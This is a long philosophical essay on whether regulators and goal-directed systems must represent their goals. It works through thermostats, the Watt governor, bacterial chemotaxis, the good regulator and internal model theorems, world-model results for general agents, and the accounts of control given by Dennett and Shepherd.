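Even when a separate signal exists, it may be unclear what the signal represents. An electronic thermostat might use a tenth of a volt for each degree, so that at 20 °C the sensor sends 2.0 volts to the comparator. A dial turned to 20 should also send 2.0 volts, but if the knob is fitted three degrees out, the dial sends 2.3 volts instead. If the heating otherwise works perfectly, the room settles at 23 °C.

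If the thermostat keeps the room at 23, the resident who set the dial to 20 will say it is inaccurate, but a researcher who applied Powers's test without seeing the dial would conclude that it was set to 23 and working well.

The researcher's answer explains the heater's behaviour. However, if the set point always represents whatever temperature the device ends up holding, nobody could set it wrongly. The set point could still go unfulfilled, for example if the boiler broke down and the room stayed at 17 °C. But "miscalibrated" would describe only the relation between the signal and the numbers printed for people to read.

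Now suppose that the knob is right but the sensor reads three degrees too low. The dial sends 2.0 volts, and the sensor also sends 2.0 volts when the room is at 23 °C. The room is as warm as before, but Powers's theory suggests that the thermostat now keeps its perceived temperature at 20 and misperceives the room. This description depends on the code that assigns temperatures to voltages. An engineer could have chosen a code on which 2.0 volts from this sensor meant 23 °C, and printed the dial to match. The same circuit would then have no fault. The comparator responds only to the difference between the two voltages, and that difference doesn't determine which temperature either voltage stands for.

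A more complicated device might give the signals more definite meanings. Suppose a cooling fan uses the same sensor and starts when the sensor sends 2.2 volts. With the badly fitted knob, the sensor sends 2.3 volts, so the fan and the heater work against each other. The faulty sensor sends 2.0 volts, so the fan stays off. The two faults now have different effects, and the conflict between fan and heater gives some reason to say that something is wrong inside the device. But the conflict doesn't show whether the heater should have stopped at 20 or the fan should have started later. Deciding that still requires knowing what the engineer intended.

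Organisms have no engineer to decide whether an internal state represents a target or the surroundings, so their history of selection would have to determine this, if anything does. In a fever, for example, the brain may raise its set point for body temperature to 39 °C, so that a patient at 37.5 °C shivers and feels cold. Doctors usually describe this as a new target rather than a misrepresentation of 37 °C, because a higher temperature can help to fight an infection. If a tumour caused the same change, people would be more tempted to call it an error, although the set point and the shivering might be the same.

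So a set point can be a real, separate cause of what a device does without having a definite content of its own. A thermostat's set point means "20 °C" mainly to the resident and the engineer.

### The Watt governor

The Watt governor, whose spinning arms move the engine's steam valve, has no separate set point. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder used it to argue that a system can regulate something very well without representing anything.

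He first described a governor that would work by computation. It would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve, move it and begin again. Such a device would need symbols for the actual speed and the desired speed. Watt's device has no such steps. Its arms obey the equation

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − c(dθ/dt),

where θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, n is the gearing between the engine and the spindle that carries the arms, l is the length of the arms, g is the acceleration due to gravity and c is a constant for friction at the hinges. The first term on the right is the effect of the spinning, which lifts the arms. Gravity pulls them down, and friction slows them. A second equation describes how the valve's position changes the engine's speed, and the angle of the arms determines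 the valve's position.

When the arms are spread and steady, the equation reduces to

cos θ = g/(l(nω)²).

When the spindle turns 60 times a minute, arms 40 cm long swing out to about 52° from the vertical. If the spindle speeds up by 5%, to 63 turns a minute, the arms rise to about 56°, and the linkage reduces the supply of steam.

No term in the equation is a desired speed, and no part of the machine stores one or subtracts the actual speed from it. The speed at which the engine settles can be calculated, and it depends on the arms, the gearing, the linkage to the valve and the load. A heavier load needs more steam, so the valve must stay further open. This requires the arms to hang lower, which they do only when the engine runs slightly slower. A mill owner who wants a different speed has to adjust the mechanism.

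Van Gelder anticipated that people would say the arm angle represents the engine's speed, and he gave several reasons against it. Standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. The angle correlates with the speed, but many things correlate without one representing the other. Even the correlation holds only when the system has settled, since the arms take time to respond. And the speed affects the angle while the angle, through the valve, affects the speed. He thought representation was too simple a notion for this continuous, mutual influence, and that the mathematics of dynamical systems described it better.

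William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that representation involves something represented, something that stands in for it and something that uses the stand-in. The governor has all three. The engine's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added arms that convert the speed into a form the valve's linkage can use. On this view, the arm angle represents the engine's speed for the valve, and someone who leaves this out has not explained why the arms are there.

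Bechtel seems to have the stronger argument about correlation, since his claim rests on how the valve uses the angle. The delay is not a serious problem for him either, because a thermometer also takes time to respond and people still say that it shows the temperature, if not always correctly. But his criterion may not determine whether the angle represents the speed or the load. Once the engine is running steadily, each load also corresponds to one angle, and the valve has to admit enough steam for the load. The only apparent reason to say that the angle represents the speed and not the load is that Watt thought of the device as a way to control speed.

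The dispute is about whether the governor's arms represent the engine's current speed. Even if Bechtel is right that they do, the governor still does not represent the speed it is supposed to maintain. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that regulation needs a separately represented target.

### Bacteria that swim toward food

The governor has a designer, so one could say that its target was in Watt's mind. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* had no designer, yet it reliably moves toward higher concentrations of certain nutrients, a behaviour called chemotaxis.

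*E. coli* swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. When the motors at their base all turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run of about a second. When some motors turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a more or less random direction. The cell is too small to reliably compare the concentration of a nutrient at its two ends, so it compares current and recent concentrations. Receptors on its surface bind the nutrient. If more are occupied than a few seconds ago, the cell makes less of a signalling molecule that causes tumbles, and the run lasts longer.

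The cell can move toward food without choosing the right direction. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres per second, running for 1.2 seconds when it happens to be heading toward the food and for 1 second when heading away. Along a line, one run each way takes it 24 micrometres forward and 20 back. Allowing for two tumbles, it moves toward the food at about 1.7 micrometres per second on average.

The comparison needs a short memory, which the cell stores in chemical tags, called methyl groups, on its receptors. One enzyme adds the tags and another removes them until the receptors' activity returns to its usual level. A bacterium in a uniform solution therefore tumbles at about the same rate whether the solution is weak or strong. Because the tags change slowly, they depend on the concentration a few seconds ago. They plausibly represent something about the surroundings, but it is much less plausible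 that anything in the cell represents the place with the most food or the state of having reached it.

In *Natural Agency* (2017), the philosopher Fermín Fulda argued that bacteria are agents even though they don't think. He criticised the assumption that agency requires cognition, because it forces people to say that bacteria either think or are mere automata. He found both options unattractive, since bacteria adapt their behaviour too well to be automata but lack the open-ended responsiveness of thinking creatures. On his ecological account, an agent is a system that can respond to affordances, which are things in its surroundings that help or hinder the pursuit of a goal. For a hungry bacterium, a rising concentration of sugar is an opportunity to feed, which it can take by making longer runs. The capacity to respond to affordances belongs to the whole organism's behaviour, so it doesn't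 depend on any internal description of the goal.

The account makes agency a matter of degree and fits the way biologists describe bacteria. But something is an affordance only relative to a goal. If the goal is whatever the behaviour converges on, Fulda's account has the same problems as the behavioural tests, including how to identify the goal when behaviour fails. *E. coli* also swims toward some chemicals that it can't use as food. A supporter of representation could say that the receptors are mistaken about food, while Fulda could say that the bacterium has a capacity to find food that fails in these circumstances. Fulda's description avoids representation, but it needs a reason for saying that the goal is food and not the chemical itself, and selection is the natural candidate.

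Fulda's argument is strongest against the view that anything with a goal must be able to describe that goal to itself. It is weaker as an argument that bacteria contain no representations, because a whole organism's agency might still depend on representations of its surroundings.

### The good regulator theorem

The claim that regulators must represent their surroundings sometimes comes with a proof. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) aimed to change the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory". They thought their theorem applied to the living brain, which would have to model its environment to regulate its owner's survival efficiently.

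Conant and Ashby distinguished regulation by error from regulation by cause. A cow's brain regulates by error when a centre in it increases heat production in response to cooler blood, since this centre cannot act until the blood has cooled. The cow regulates by cause when someone blows ice-cold air past it. Its blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the cow reacts before its blood cools. Conant and Ashby considered regulation by error primitive, because it always leaves some variation, and they concentrated on regulation by cause.

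An example makes the theorem easier to follow. Someone keeps a bottle of wine in a shed and can either run a heater there at different levels or carry the bottle to a cellar. The table gives the bottle's temperature on two kinds of night.

| Outside | No heating | Low heating | High heating | Cellar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0 °C | 10 °C | 20 °C | 12 °C |
| 10 °C | 10 °C | 20 °C | 30 °C | 12 °C |

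Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how much they vary. If both kinds of night are equally common and the owner always uses low heating, the bottle is at 10 °C half the time and 20 °C the other half, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the owner uses high heating on the colder nights and low heating on the milder ones, the bottle is always at 20 °C and the entropy is zero.

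Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to a given state of the system with the same action. If a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes, then shifting some probability toward whichever outcome is already more common would make the outcomes less varied, so that regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator may still alternate between actions with the same outcome, for example by tossing a coin to choose between two identical heaters, but the simplest one does not, because the coin toss doesn't improve the result. This regulator therefore maps each state of the system to one action, and they called this mapping a model.

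This is much less than most people mean by "model". The owner who always carries the bottle to the cellar also achieves zero entropy without needing to know anything about the weather, since the mapping assigns the same action to both kinds of night. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) also objected, in *General agents contain world models*, that the supposed model could be a constant function. John Wentworth, quoted in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, called the title's claim "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them. The criticism seems correct. The proof shows that an optimal regulator doesn't need to behave randomly, which is a reasonable result but not enough to base a theory of the brain on.

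The theorem has even less to do with representing a target. Conant and Ashby included a set of good outcomes in their general description of regulation, but replaced it with entropy before stating the theorem. By that measure, keeping the wine at 20 °C, 12 °C or 10 °C is equally successful, since each gives zero entropy. Regulation that always kept the wine at 20 °C would count as perfect even if the owner wanted it at 12 °C.

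### What an integral controller stores

Control engineers have a more demanding result, the internal model principle. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) showed that a regulator must meet two conditions to keep working when the system's parameters change slightly. It must receive feedback from the variable it regulates, and it must contain, inside the feedback loop, a model of the dynamic structure of the reference and disturbance signals it has to handle. They developed the principle further in a better-known 1976 paper.

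A change to the heating system shows what this means. The earlier heater produced heat in proportion to the shortfall, so it always left the room slightly too cold. An integral controller instead keeps a running total. Every hour, it adds half of the current shortfall to its stored level of heating, u, so that

new u = old u + 0.5(20 − T).

As before, the room's temperature T is the outside temperature plus u. The stored value stops changing only when T is exactly 20 °C, so when it is 5 °C outside, u settles at 15.

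Now suppose the outside temperature drops to −5 °C. With u still at 15, the room falls to 10 °C, a shortfall of 10 degrees, so the controller raises u to 20. The room warms to 15 °C, and u rises to 22.5, then to 23.75 and so on toward 25, while the room returns to 20 °C. Anyone who knows the set point can then find the outside temperature by subtracting u from 20, although the controller has no outdoor sensor.

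This looks like a limited representation of the weather, because u tracks how much heating the room needs. If someone lights a stove that warms the room by 5 degrees when it is 5 °C outside, u settles at 10, the same value as when it is 10 °C outside and the stove is unlit. If the sensor wire fails so that the controller registers no error, the heating stays at 25 and the room stays at 20 °C until conditions change, which a controller that reacted only to the present error could not achieve. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) recalled Mark Twain's account of a river pilot who steered by the shape of the river in his head. The controller similarly relies on stored information, although it stores only a single number.

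The "model" in the principle is the rule by which the stored value changes, not the value itself. With no error, the stored value stays constant, as the outside temperature does after a sudden change. The controller can therefore cancel any constant disturbance completely. If the outside temperature instead falls by 1 degree every hour, u has to rise by 1 every hour. This requires a lasting shortfall of 2 degrees, so the room stays at 18 °C. To remove this error, the controller needs a second running total, which lets the heating keep rising with no error. To cancel a regular daily cycle completely, it needs a part that oscillates once a day.

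Wonham proved a more abstract version using only sets and functions. He assumed that the whole system settles into a stable pattern from any starting state and that regulation is then perfect. He also assumed that outside influences affect the controller only when there is an error, and that the controller's behaviour carries enough information to distinguish the states of the outside world. Under these assumptions, the controller contains a faithful copy of the outside world's dynamics.

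Some of these conditions are hard to meet. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, pointed out that many controllers keep reacting while the outcome is acceptable. For example, if the temperature of a noisy room is allowed to vary by a degree, the controller must respond to the noise even while the temperature is within that margin, to keep it there. They also found it hard to justify the assumption that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. The integral controller meets that condition only because everything else about the room is fixed. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objected that the definition of "internal model" in both this principle and the good regulator theorem is so permissive that it covers systems that do not use one.

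Baltieri and colleagues also observed that the model is a map between two systems that an outside observer draws. The map shows that the controller's workings reflect those of its surroundings, perhaps because an engineer designed it that way, but it need not correspond to a separate part that the controller uses. Thobani's objection is less damaging for the integral controller, because its running total is a separate part and affects the heating. Biologists have applied the same idea to bacteria, whose methyl groups accumulate much as u does.

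The internal model principle comes closer than the good regulator theorem to a claim about targets, because the signals to be modelled include the reference. To follow without error a target that rises steadily through the morning, a thermostat needs an internal model of a steady rise. This model describes how the target changes but doesn't contain its value. The running total is the same kind of model whether the resident wants 20 °C or 23 °C, and a stored value of 15 could go with a target of 20 °C when it is 5 °C outside or 23 °C when it is 8 °C outside. The target's value comes from the dial and is a given in the principle.

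### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, pursued the same goal as the 1970 theorem but changed the meaning of "model". In their sense, a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about its surroundings. They proved that every good regulator has a model in this sense, assuming discrete time steps and no randomness. They did not assume that the regulator can observe everything around it.

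Each combined state of the regulator and its environment leads to exactly one next state. The observer chooses a "good set" of these combined states. The regulator counts as good if the good set has a non-empty subset that the system never leaves once inside.

A simple thermostat can illustrate the proof. The room warms by 1 degree per step when the heater is on and cools by 1 degree when it is off. The heater switches on when the temperature falls to 19 °C, switches off when it reaches 21 °C and otherwise stays as it is. If the heater is on at 19 °C, the system goes through the following states:

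- on at 19 °C
- on at 20 °C
- off at 21 °C
- off at 20 °C

The cycle then repeats. The observer can say that when the heater is on, the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and when it is off, at 20 or 21 °C.

These beliefs also update correctly. If the heater is on, the thermostat believes that the next temperature will be 20 or 21 °C. If the sensor then registers 21 °C, the heater switches off, and the new belief, "20 or 21", includes the true temperature. A perfect reasoner would conclude that it is exactly 21 °C. Virgo and colleagues allow the regulator to discard such details, as long as it never rules out a possibility that the evidence leaves open.

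The theorem applies to every good regulator because the interpretation can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its one "belief" never changes, however complicated the door's surroundings are. Virgo and colleagues accept this and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs would change in detailed ways with each clue. They do not yet have a way to measure where a given system lies between these extremes. They also stress that a different observer could attribute different beliefs to the same system, although the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system.

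The observer also chooses the goal, or good set, perhaps because a designer specified it or because a biologist has a hypothesis about an organism's evolution. The thermostat in the example is a good regulator for keeping the room between 19 and 21 °C, but it is equally good for keeping it between 15 and 25 °C, and an observer can find beliefs to go with either goal. Nothing in the theorem favours the narrower one, so we can't conclude from it that a thermostat represents the temperature it is supposed to maintain.

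### World models in general agents

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result about more capable agents, which can pursue many different goals, including long sequences of sub-goals. They showed that anyone who can observe how such an agent would act for each goal can reconstruct the probabilities of its environment's responses to its actions. They call these probabilities a world model.

The proof works by giving the agent choices. For example, a robot might face a sticky door that opens on 70% of attempts. The experimenter sets it a goal that it can achieve in two ways. If it first turns left, the door must open at most k times in the next 100 attempts. If it first turns right, the door must open more than k times. An ideal robot turns right when k is 69 or less and left when k is 70 or more, because those choices are more likely to succeed. An experimenter who knows nothing about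 the door can find this switching point by varying k, and conclude that the door opens about 70% of the time.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allowed for a failure rate δ. An agent with δ = 0.1 achieves each goal with at least 90% of the best possible probability. If it can do this for goals of up to n sub-goals, and P is the true probability of some transition in the environment, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

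√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a probability of 0.7, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of up to 101 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.07. It gets smaller as the goals get longer.

The result assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities of moving between states do not change. It also assumes that the agent observes the full state and does not act at random. Richens and colleagues tested a version of their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply, but the reconstruction was still accurate on average when the agents did well on most long goals.

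Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the last two assumptions and showed that a smaller range of goals is enough. A competent agent cannot hide its knowledge by tossing a coin between the two options. If one option has a 90% chance of success and the other 10%, tossing a coin succeeds only half the time, which is not good enough. The agent has to favour the better option, and this preference reveals which one is better. The proof for agents that act at random requires a failure rate below one half.

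This theorem avoids the main objection to the older ones because a constant mapping would not satisfy it. The reconstructed model has to match the actual environment. The theorem also differs from the approach of Virgo and colleagues, because the model is not just one that an observer could consistently attribute. But the theorem doesn't apply to every regulator. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent competent only at goals for the next step need not have a world model. A thermostat with one fixed goal is even further from their definition of a general agent.

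They also specified that a world model in this sense is information present in the agent's overall pattern of choices. The proof doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan, or that any internal state stands for the door. Whether that information counts as representation depends on whether representation requires such a state.

The agents in this theorem receive their goal as an input, in the form of a formula that specifies what to achieve. At every step, the agent's action depends on this formula and on what has happened so far. The theorem doesn't prove that the agent represents these formulas internally, though it may well do so, since it has to respond correctly to an enormous variety of them. The experimenter supplies the goal throughout, so the agent doesn't need to remember it. None of these theorems, old or new, shows that a regulator must represent its own goal, because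 in each of them the goal is either absent or given from outside.

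## Why some accounts of goals and control require representation

A regulator can work well without representing its goal, so successful control cannot show that goals need representation. Some philosophers argue instead from cases of failure, in which people search for things that do not exist. Others think that a controller must have a wish or an intention that its behaviour serves.

### Searches for things that do not exist

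In 1859, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an undiscovered planet was disturbing Mercury's orbit. For decades, astronomers searched near the Sun for this planet, which they called Vulcan. They were searching for Vulcan even though it does not exist and so never affected their telescopes or their eyes.

Searches like this are a problem for behavioural tests of a goal. Taylor raised the problem in 1950, and Scheffler, who described the cat at the mousehole, developed it in *Thoughts on teleology* (1958). Tugby's *Teleology* explains why it is hard to avoid. Braithwaite and Nagel's test is whether behaviour can reach its goal by several routes, but no route leads to something that does not exist. If they stop requiring success, they can no longer say which goal the behaviour has. An astronomer who sweeps a telescope along the edge of the Sun could be looking for Vulcan, a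 comet or sunspots. Tugby thinks there should be a fact about which of these the astronomer is looking for, and that the behaviour alone does not determine it.

Feedback theories have more trouble explaining the pursuit of an object that doesn't exist than the pursuit of an outcome that never occurs. A heater's sensor responds to the room, which exists even if the boiler breaks and the room never gets warm. A target-seeking torpedo steers by signals from its target, so it has nothing to steer by if the target doesn't exist. A feedback theorist could reply that an astronomer searching for a nonexistent object still gets feedback from a record of the sky already covered, with the unsearched part as the error. This might explain why the telescope keeps moving, but someone looking for a comet in the same region would keep the same record, so the record doesn't determine what the astronomer is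 looking for.

Asking what would have happened if the search had gone better is also not enough. Scheffler's example of a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door has the same difficulty as the cat and the salmon. The dog wants to get out, but if the door opened on a deep frost, it might decide to stay. Tugby points out that adding "provided its goal did not change" would put the word "goal" into the definition of a goal.

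Impossible goals make this approach even less promising. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes tried for years to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass, which Ferdinand von Lindemann proved impossible in 1882. On the standard theory of conditionals, any statement about what would have happened if something logically impossible had been the case is automatically true. So it is true that Hobbes would have celebrated if he had squared the circle, and also true that he would have wept. We therefore can't use such statements to work out what he was trying to do. We could learn more by asking what he would have done if he had believed he had succeeded, but then we would already be assuming that he could represent a squared circle.

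### An internal state with the goal as its content

A representation of the goal would solve both problems. A representation can exist when its object does not, and two people who make the same movements can represent different objects. Woodfield defended a theory of this kind in *Teleology* (1976), which shares its title with Tugby's later book. He distinguished externalist theories, which identify goal-directed behaviour by its outward form alone, from internalist theories, which also refer to processes inside the thing that behaves.

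On Woodfield's analysis of purposive behaviour, an agent does something, roughly, because the agent believes it will contribute to a good outcome. The astronomers turned their telescopes toward the Sun because they thought this would help them find Vulcan, which they considered worth finding. Their goal was therefore definite from the start, whatever they later saw. An internalist theory need not require such beliefs. A theory that required only a sensor and a switch would also refer to internal processes, but it would not give them any content.

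*Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology* (2022) criticizes Woodfield for using "good" to mean "desired" when he discusses purposes and the functions of artefacts, but "beneficial" when he discusses biological functions. It also criticizes him for taking all goals to be desired. Someone who shuts a window only because a housemate insists has the goal of shutting it, but may not want it shut. Woodfield could reply that this person wants to avoid an argument. Even if that reply fails, the objection challenges only the claim that goals must be desired, not the claim that they must be represented, because the person still has a shut window in mind.

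Simple machines are a more serious difficulty. Tugby describes Adams's 1979 proposal that a thermostat represents its target by the position of its dial. Feedback would then depend on a representation of the target, so the target itself need not exist. Tugby doubts that a device without anything like a mind can literally represent a temperature, and he cites Woodfield's view that such talk is a metaphor or an analogy. The thermostat with the badly fitted knob gives another reason for doubt, since nothing in its circuit determined which temperature a voltage stood for. A supporter of Woodfield can accept these doubts and say that thermostats have goals only by analogy.

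Being directed at something that does not exist is also not enough to establish representation. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even if it never touches any. The philosopher George Molnar concluded from such cases that physical powers have a kind of intentionality, which would mean that even electrons have it. According to Tugby, few philosophers have agreed with him. Anyone who says that the astronomers represented Vulcan, but that salt does not represent dissolving, needs a further criterion for representation.

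One mark of representation is that it matters how the object is described. Someone can believe that George Orwell wrote *1984* without believing that Eric Blair did, although Orwell and Blair were the same man. Goals can also depend on a description. A collector who wants a book signed by Orwell may throw away one signed "Eric Blair". But a thermostat that holds a room at 20 °C also holds it at 68 °F, and nothing about how it works makes one description more accurate than the other. By this standard, the collector represents a goal and the thermostat does not. The standard may be too strict for animals, since it is hard to say whether a cat at a mousehole is waiting for a mouse, for food or for something small that moves.

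Tugby also suspects that the appeal to representation is circular, because intentionality may itself depend on purposes. According to teleosemantic theories, for example, what a state represents depends on biological functions. A theorist can avoid the circle by using natural selection to explain functions, functions to explain representation, and representation to explain goals. Tugby can't do this, because he thinks that functions ultimately depend on goals.

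### How much can be explained without representation?

According to the causal account of implicit goal-directedness, most goals need no representation. The exception is a physically impossible goal, which a system probably cannot have without representing it, because striving against the laws of nature takes imagination.

Suppose someone sets a freezer's dial to −300 °C, which is below absolute zero. The compressor never stops, and it needs no imagination to keep running. But it would run just as long at −280 °C, which is also impossible, or at −100 °C, which is possible but too cold for this freezer to reach. Only the dial's position distinguishes these cases, so either it represents a temperature or the freezer has no definite impossible goal. Both options are compatible with the claim that an impossible goal must be represented, but the first implies that representation requires much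 less than imagination does.

Barandiaran and Rama try to explain how an agent can fail without relying on representation or a history of selection. They begin with a problem for their own idea that goals are attractors. If every attractor were a goal, whatever state an animal ended up in would be its goal, so it could never fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. They avoid this by setting requirements for how an action begins, proceeds and ends, including what the agent does after failing.

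How an action begins matters because someone who finds a 50-euro note in the street bends down to pick it up, but was not walking there to find it. After a failure, the agent may adjust the attempt, try a different method or give up in favour of another goal. A party guest who wants ginger ale might look in the fridge and the pantry, then try a shop and finally a café. A faulty washing machine that repeats its cycle endlessly is also persistent, but its repetitions do not depend on whether the clothes are clean.

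Barandiaran and Rama apply this account to a well-known mistake that infants make at around 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant searches at A again. Some infants look toward B while moving toward A.

On their explanation, the infant's motor memory of the earlier searches draws it toward A, while its short-term memory of where the toy went draws it toward B. The mistake is a failure to coordinate these tendencies, so we don't need to know what evolution selected the behaviour for. Some evidence also suggests that the infant's goal is the toy, not place A. Infants look at the people around them more often right after an unsuccessful search, and psychologists have told Barandiaran and Rama that infants sometimes go straight on to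 search at B. This second observation is informal, and would be worth studying systematically because what follows a failure is so important to the account.

For Barandiaran and Rama, representation is optional, and a goal need not be explicitly encoded anywhere. They require that the whole course of an action, including its possible endings, be implied at every moment of the action, but they allow for different theories of what this involves. A behaviourist could describe this in terms of dispositions, and a cognitive scientist in terms of representations of future states. Enactivists, who explain the mind by an organism's active engagement with its surroundings, could describe it in terms of "virtualities".

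They may rely on representation more than this suggests. The infant's short-term memory of the toy's location looks like a representation because it can be out of date, for example if the adult secretly moves the toy again. But it represents the surroundings, not the goal, so they could accept this without giving up their main claim.

Absent goals are harder to explain for an account that does without representation. Its proponents mention a migratory bird that flies to a breeding ground ruined by climate change, and a musician who trains to perform in a concert hall that no longer stands. The bird poses no special difficulty, because its habits could have formed while the site was still suitable. It is less clear what directs the musician's practice at that hall and not at another of the same size, unless the musician thinks of that hall in particular. The search for the planet Vulcan is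 harder still to explain, because a planet that never existed can't have shaped anyone's habits. The account therefore seems to explain many failures without a represented goal, but probably not searches for purely imaginary things.

They also deny that machines have purposes of their own. A machine that fails to do what its designer wanted typically faces no consequences for its own continued existence, whereas an organism's habits depend on one another and can break down. Their reason for denying that a thermostat has a purpose therefore has little to do with representation.

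### Which part of a heating loop is the controller?

Another argument for wants or representations begins with the two-way influence in a feedback loop. The surrounding temperature makes a thermostat switch, and the heating system partly produces that temperature, so the heating system partly controls the thermostat. Taylor remarked in 1950 that "a thermostat controls, and is in turn controlled by, temperature". In *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out* (1982), Glanville concluded that which part is the controller "depends on a point of view".

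The earlier heating example supports Glanville more than one might expect. With a gain of 50, a set point of 20 °C and an outside temperature of 5 °C, the room settles at 14.71 °C. Suppose the burner becomes worn and produces a tenth less heat for the same signal. The room cools slightly, the signal gets stronger and the room settles at 14.67 °C. The loop has kept the heater's output almost unchanged despite the worn burner, so someone interested in the burner could say that the room regulates it.

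The symmetry is only partial. If the outside temperature falls to −5 °C, the heater's output rises to 24.5 degrees while the room cools by only a fifth of a degree. The loop therefore holds the room's temperature steady against both the weather and the worn burner, but holds the heater's output steady only against the burner. This difference doesn't depend on anyone's point of view, but it concerns which quantity is more stable and leaves open why one part deserves to be called the controller.

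One answer is that the controller is the part that wants something. The room doesn't want the heater to do anything. If the thermostat has something like a wish for 20 °C, then the thermostat is the controller. This answer also explains why the roles can seem to change. A technician who wants to test the burner may open a window so that the cold air keeps it running. The technician is then using the room to control the heater, although the room and heater are connected just as before. But if the thermostat has no wants, this answer doesn't identify any part of the loop as the controller, and it is the resident who controls the temperature, using the thermostat.

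The alternative is to identify the controller as the part whose set point the other part can't change. A thermostat's dial stays at 20 however cold the room gets, but if the resident turns it to 23, the room warms by 2.94 degrees. The blogger tsvibt (2022) uses "cybernetic control" for a related arrangement, in which one thing sets a criterion that a generally less capable thing applies, as when someone sets a thermostat's target. Nobody can do this to the room, because it has no target to set.

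tsvibt also shows why having an effect on something is different from determining how it turns out. If someone sets a thermostat to 90 °F and turns on an air conditioner, the room will still get hot, but the furnace will have to work harder. In the heating example, an air conditioner that removed 5 degrees would raise the heating from 14.7 to 19.6 degrees, but would cool the room by only a tenth of a degree. It would have a large effect on the heater and almost none on the outcome.

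A part does not count as the controller just because the other part cannot change something about it. The thermostat can't change the room's insulation, but that doesn't make the room the controller. The relevant difference is that the temperature follows the set point closely and hardly depends on the insulation. But this criterion would still make the bowl a controller, since the marble cannot change the bowl's shape and comes to rest where that shape determines. To exclude the bowl, an account must also require a separate link from a measured error to a correction, as the best structural reply to Bedau does.

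With that addition, the set-point answer seems better than the one about wants, at least for deciding which part of a loop is the controller. It explains the asymmetry by what the set point does, without requiring the set point to be about anything. It would be harder to apply to a thermostat that lowered its own set point whenever the house was slow to warm up, because the room would then influence the set point. But a fixed rule would still determine how the set point changed, and one could apply the same test to that rule.

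### Dennett's definition and its wants

Some philosophers define control partly by what the controller wants. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett says that one thing controls another if it can get the other into any state in the other's "normal range" that the controller wants. If the controller wants the other thing to be in a state that is possible for it, but cannot produce that state, its control is to that extent incomplete.

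The definition makes control a matter of degree. A driver whose steering no longer turns right has lost part of her control over the car. It seems more sensible to judge her control by all the directions she might want to take than by only those she actually wants, since otherwise she could regain full control by ceasing to want to turn right. Similarly, a thermostat connected only to a heater would have partial control. It could keep a room at 25 °C in winter, but it couldn't cool the room to 15 °C on a hot day.

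Applying Dennett's definition of control to a thermostat assumes that the thermostat can want something. Gentry quotes the definition in *Extended Control Systems*, notes that Dennett did not restrict "wants" and "desires" to human states, and suggests that "goal-states" might be a better term. Gentry's example is a sports photographer who uses autofocus at a 100-metre race. The autofocus system has the goal of bringing the runners into focus, and it moves the lenses until the runners are in focus. The photographer wants the autofocus system to be on and switches it on, so the photographer controls the autofocus system, which controls the lenses.

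The broader wording makes the definition fit ordinary machines but also less informative. If a goal-state is any internal setting that brings about a matching outcome, Dennett's definition is close to the one engineers use, but if a goal-state has to be about the outcome, one must still show that the autofocus system has one. Dennett's definition by itself therefore gives little support to the claim that control needs representation, because its meaning depends on how one understands "wants".

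### Shepherd's measure of control

Shepherd requires representation more explicitly in *The Contours of Control*. He holds that controlled behaviour serves a motivational state, such as an intention or a desire, and that this state must represent an event or a state of affairs. The state must also be able to help cause what it represents, or at least attempts to bring it about, in the right way. Philosophers have found it hard to say what the right way is.

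Shepherd focuses on intentions and takes their content to be a plan. A basketball player, for example, may plan to face the basket, find the rim, aim just beyond its front edge, follow through and make the shot. The more closely her behaviour matches the plan, the more control she exercises, provided the match isn't due to luck.

His example of luck is Frankie, a baseball player who has never hit a home run. When his coach puts a ball on a stand, Frankie hits the stand more often than the ball. After watching a film about believing in oneself, he shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run and swings hard. The ball lands just beyond the fence. Frankie's intention caused the swing, and the result matched the intention, but he hardly controlled where the ball went. If the pitch had come an inch higher or a mile per hour faster, he would probably have missed.

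Shepherd therefore measures how much control someone has by how often they would succeed across a range of circumstances if they had the same intention and tried to carry it out in each one. The range has to be large and sensibly chosen. If it contained only Frankie's home run and one miss, his success rate would be one half, and we would learn very little about how much control he has.

In another example, Bill throws darts in 100 circumstances and intends to hit the bullseye each time. On Shepherd's figures, Bill has a different degree of control for each standard of success.

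| Standard of success | Throws that meet it | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|
| Hits the bullseye | 11 of 100 | 0.11 |
| Lands within one inch of it | 46 of 100 | 0.46 |
| Lands within five inches of it | 82 of 100 | 0.82 |

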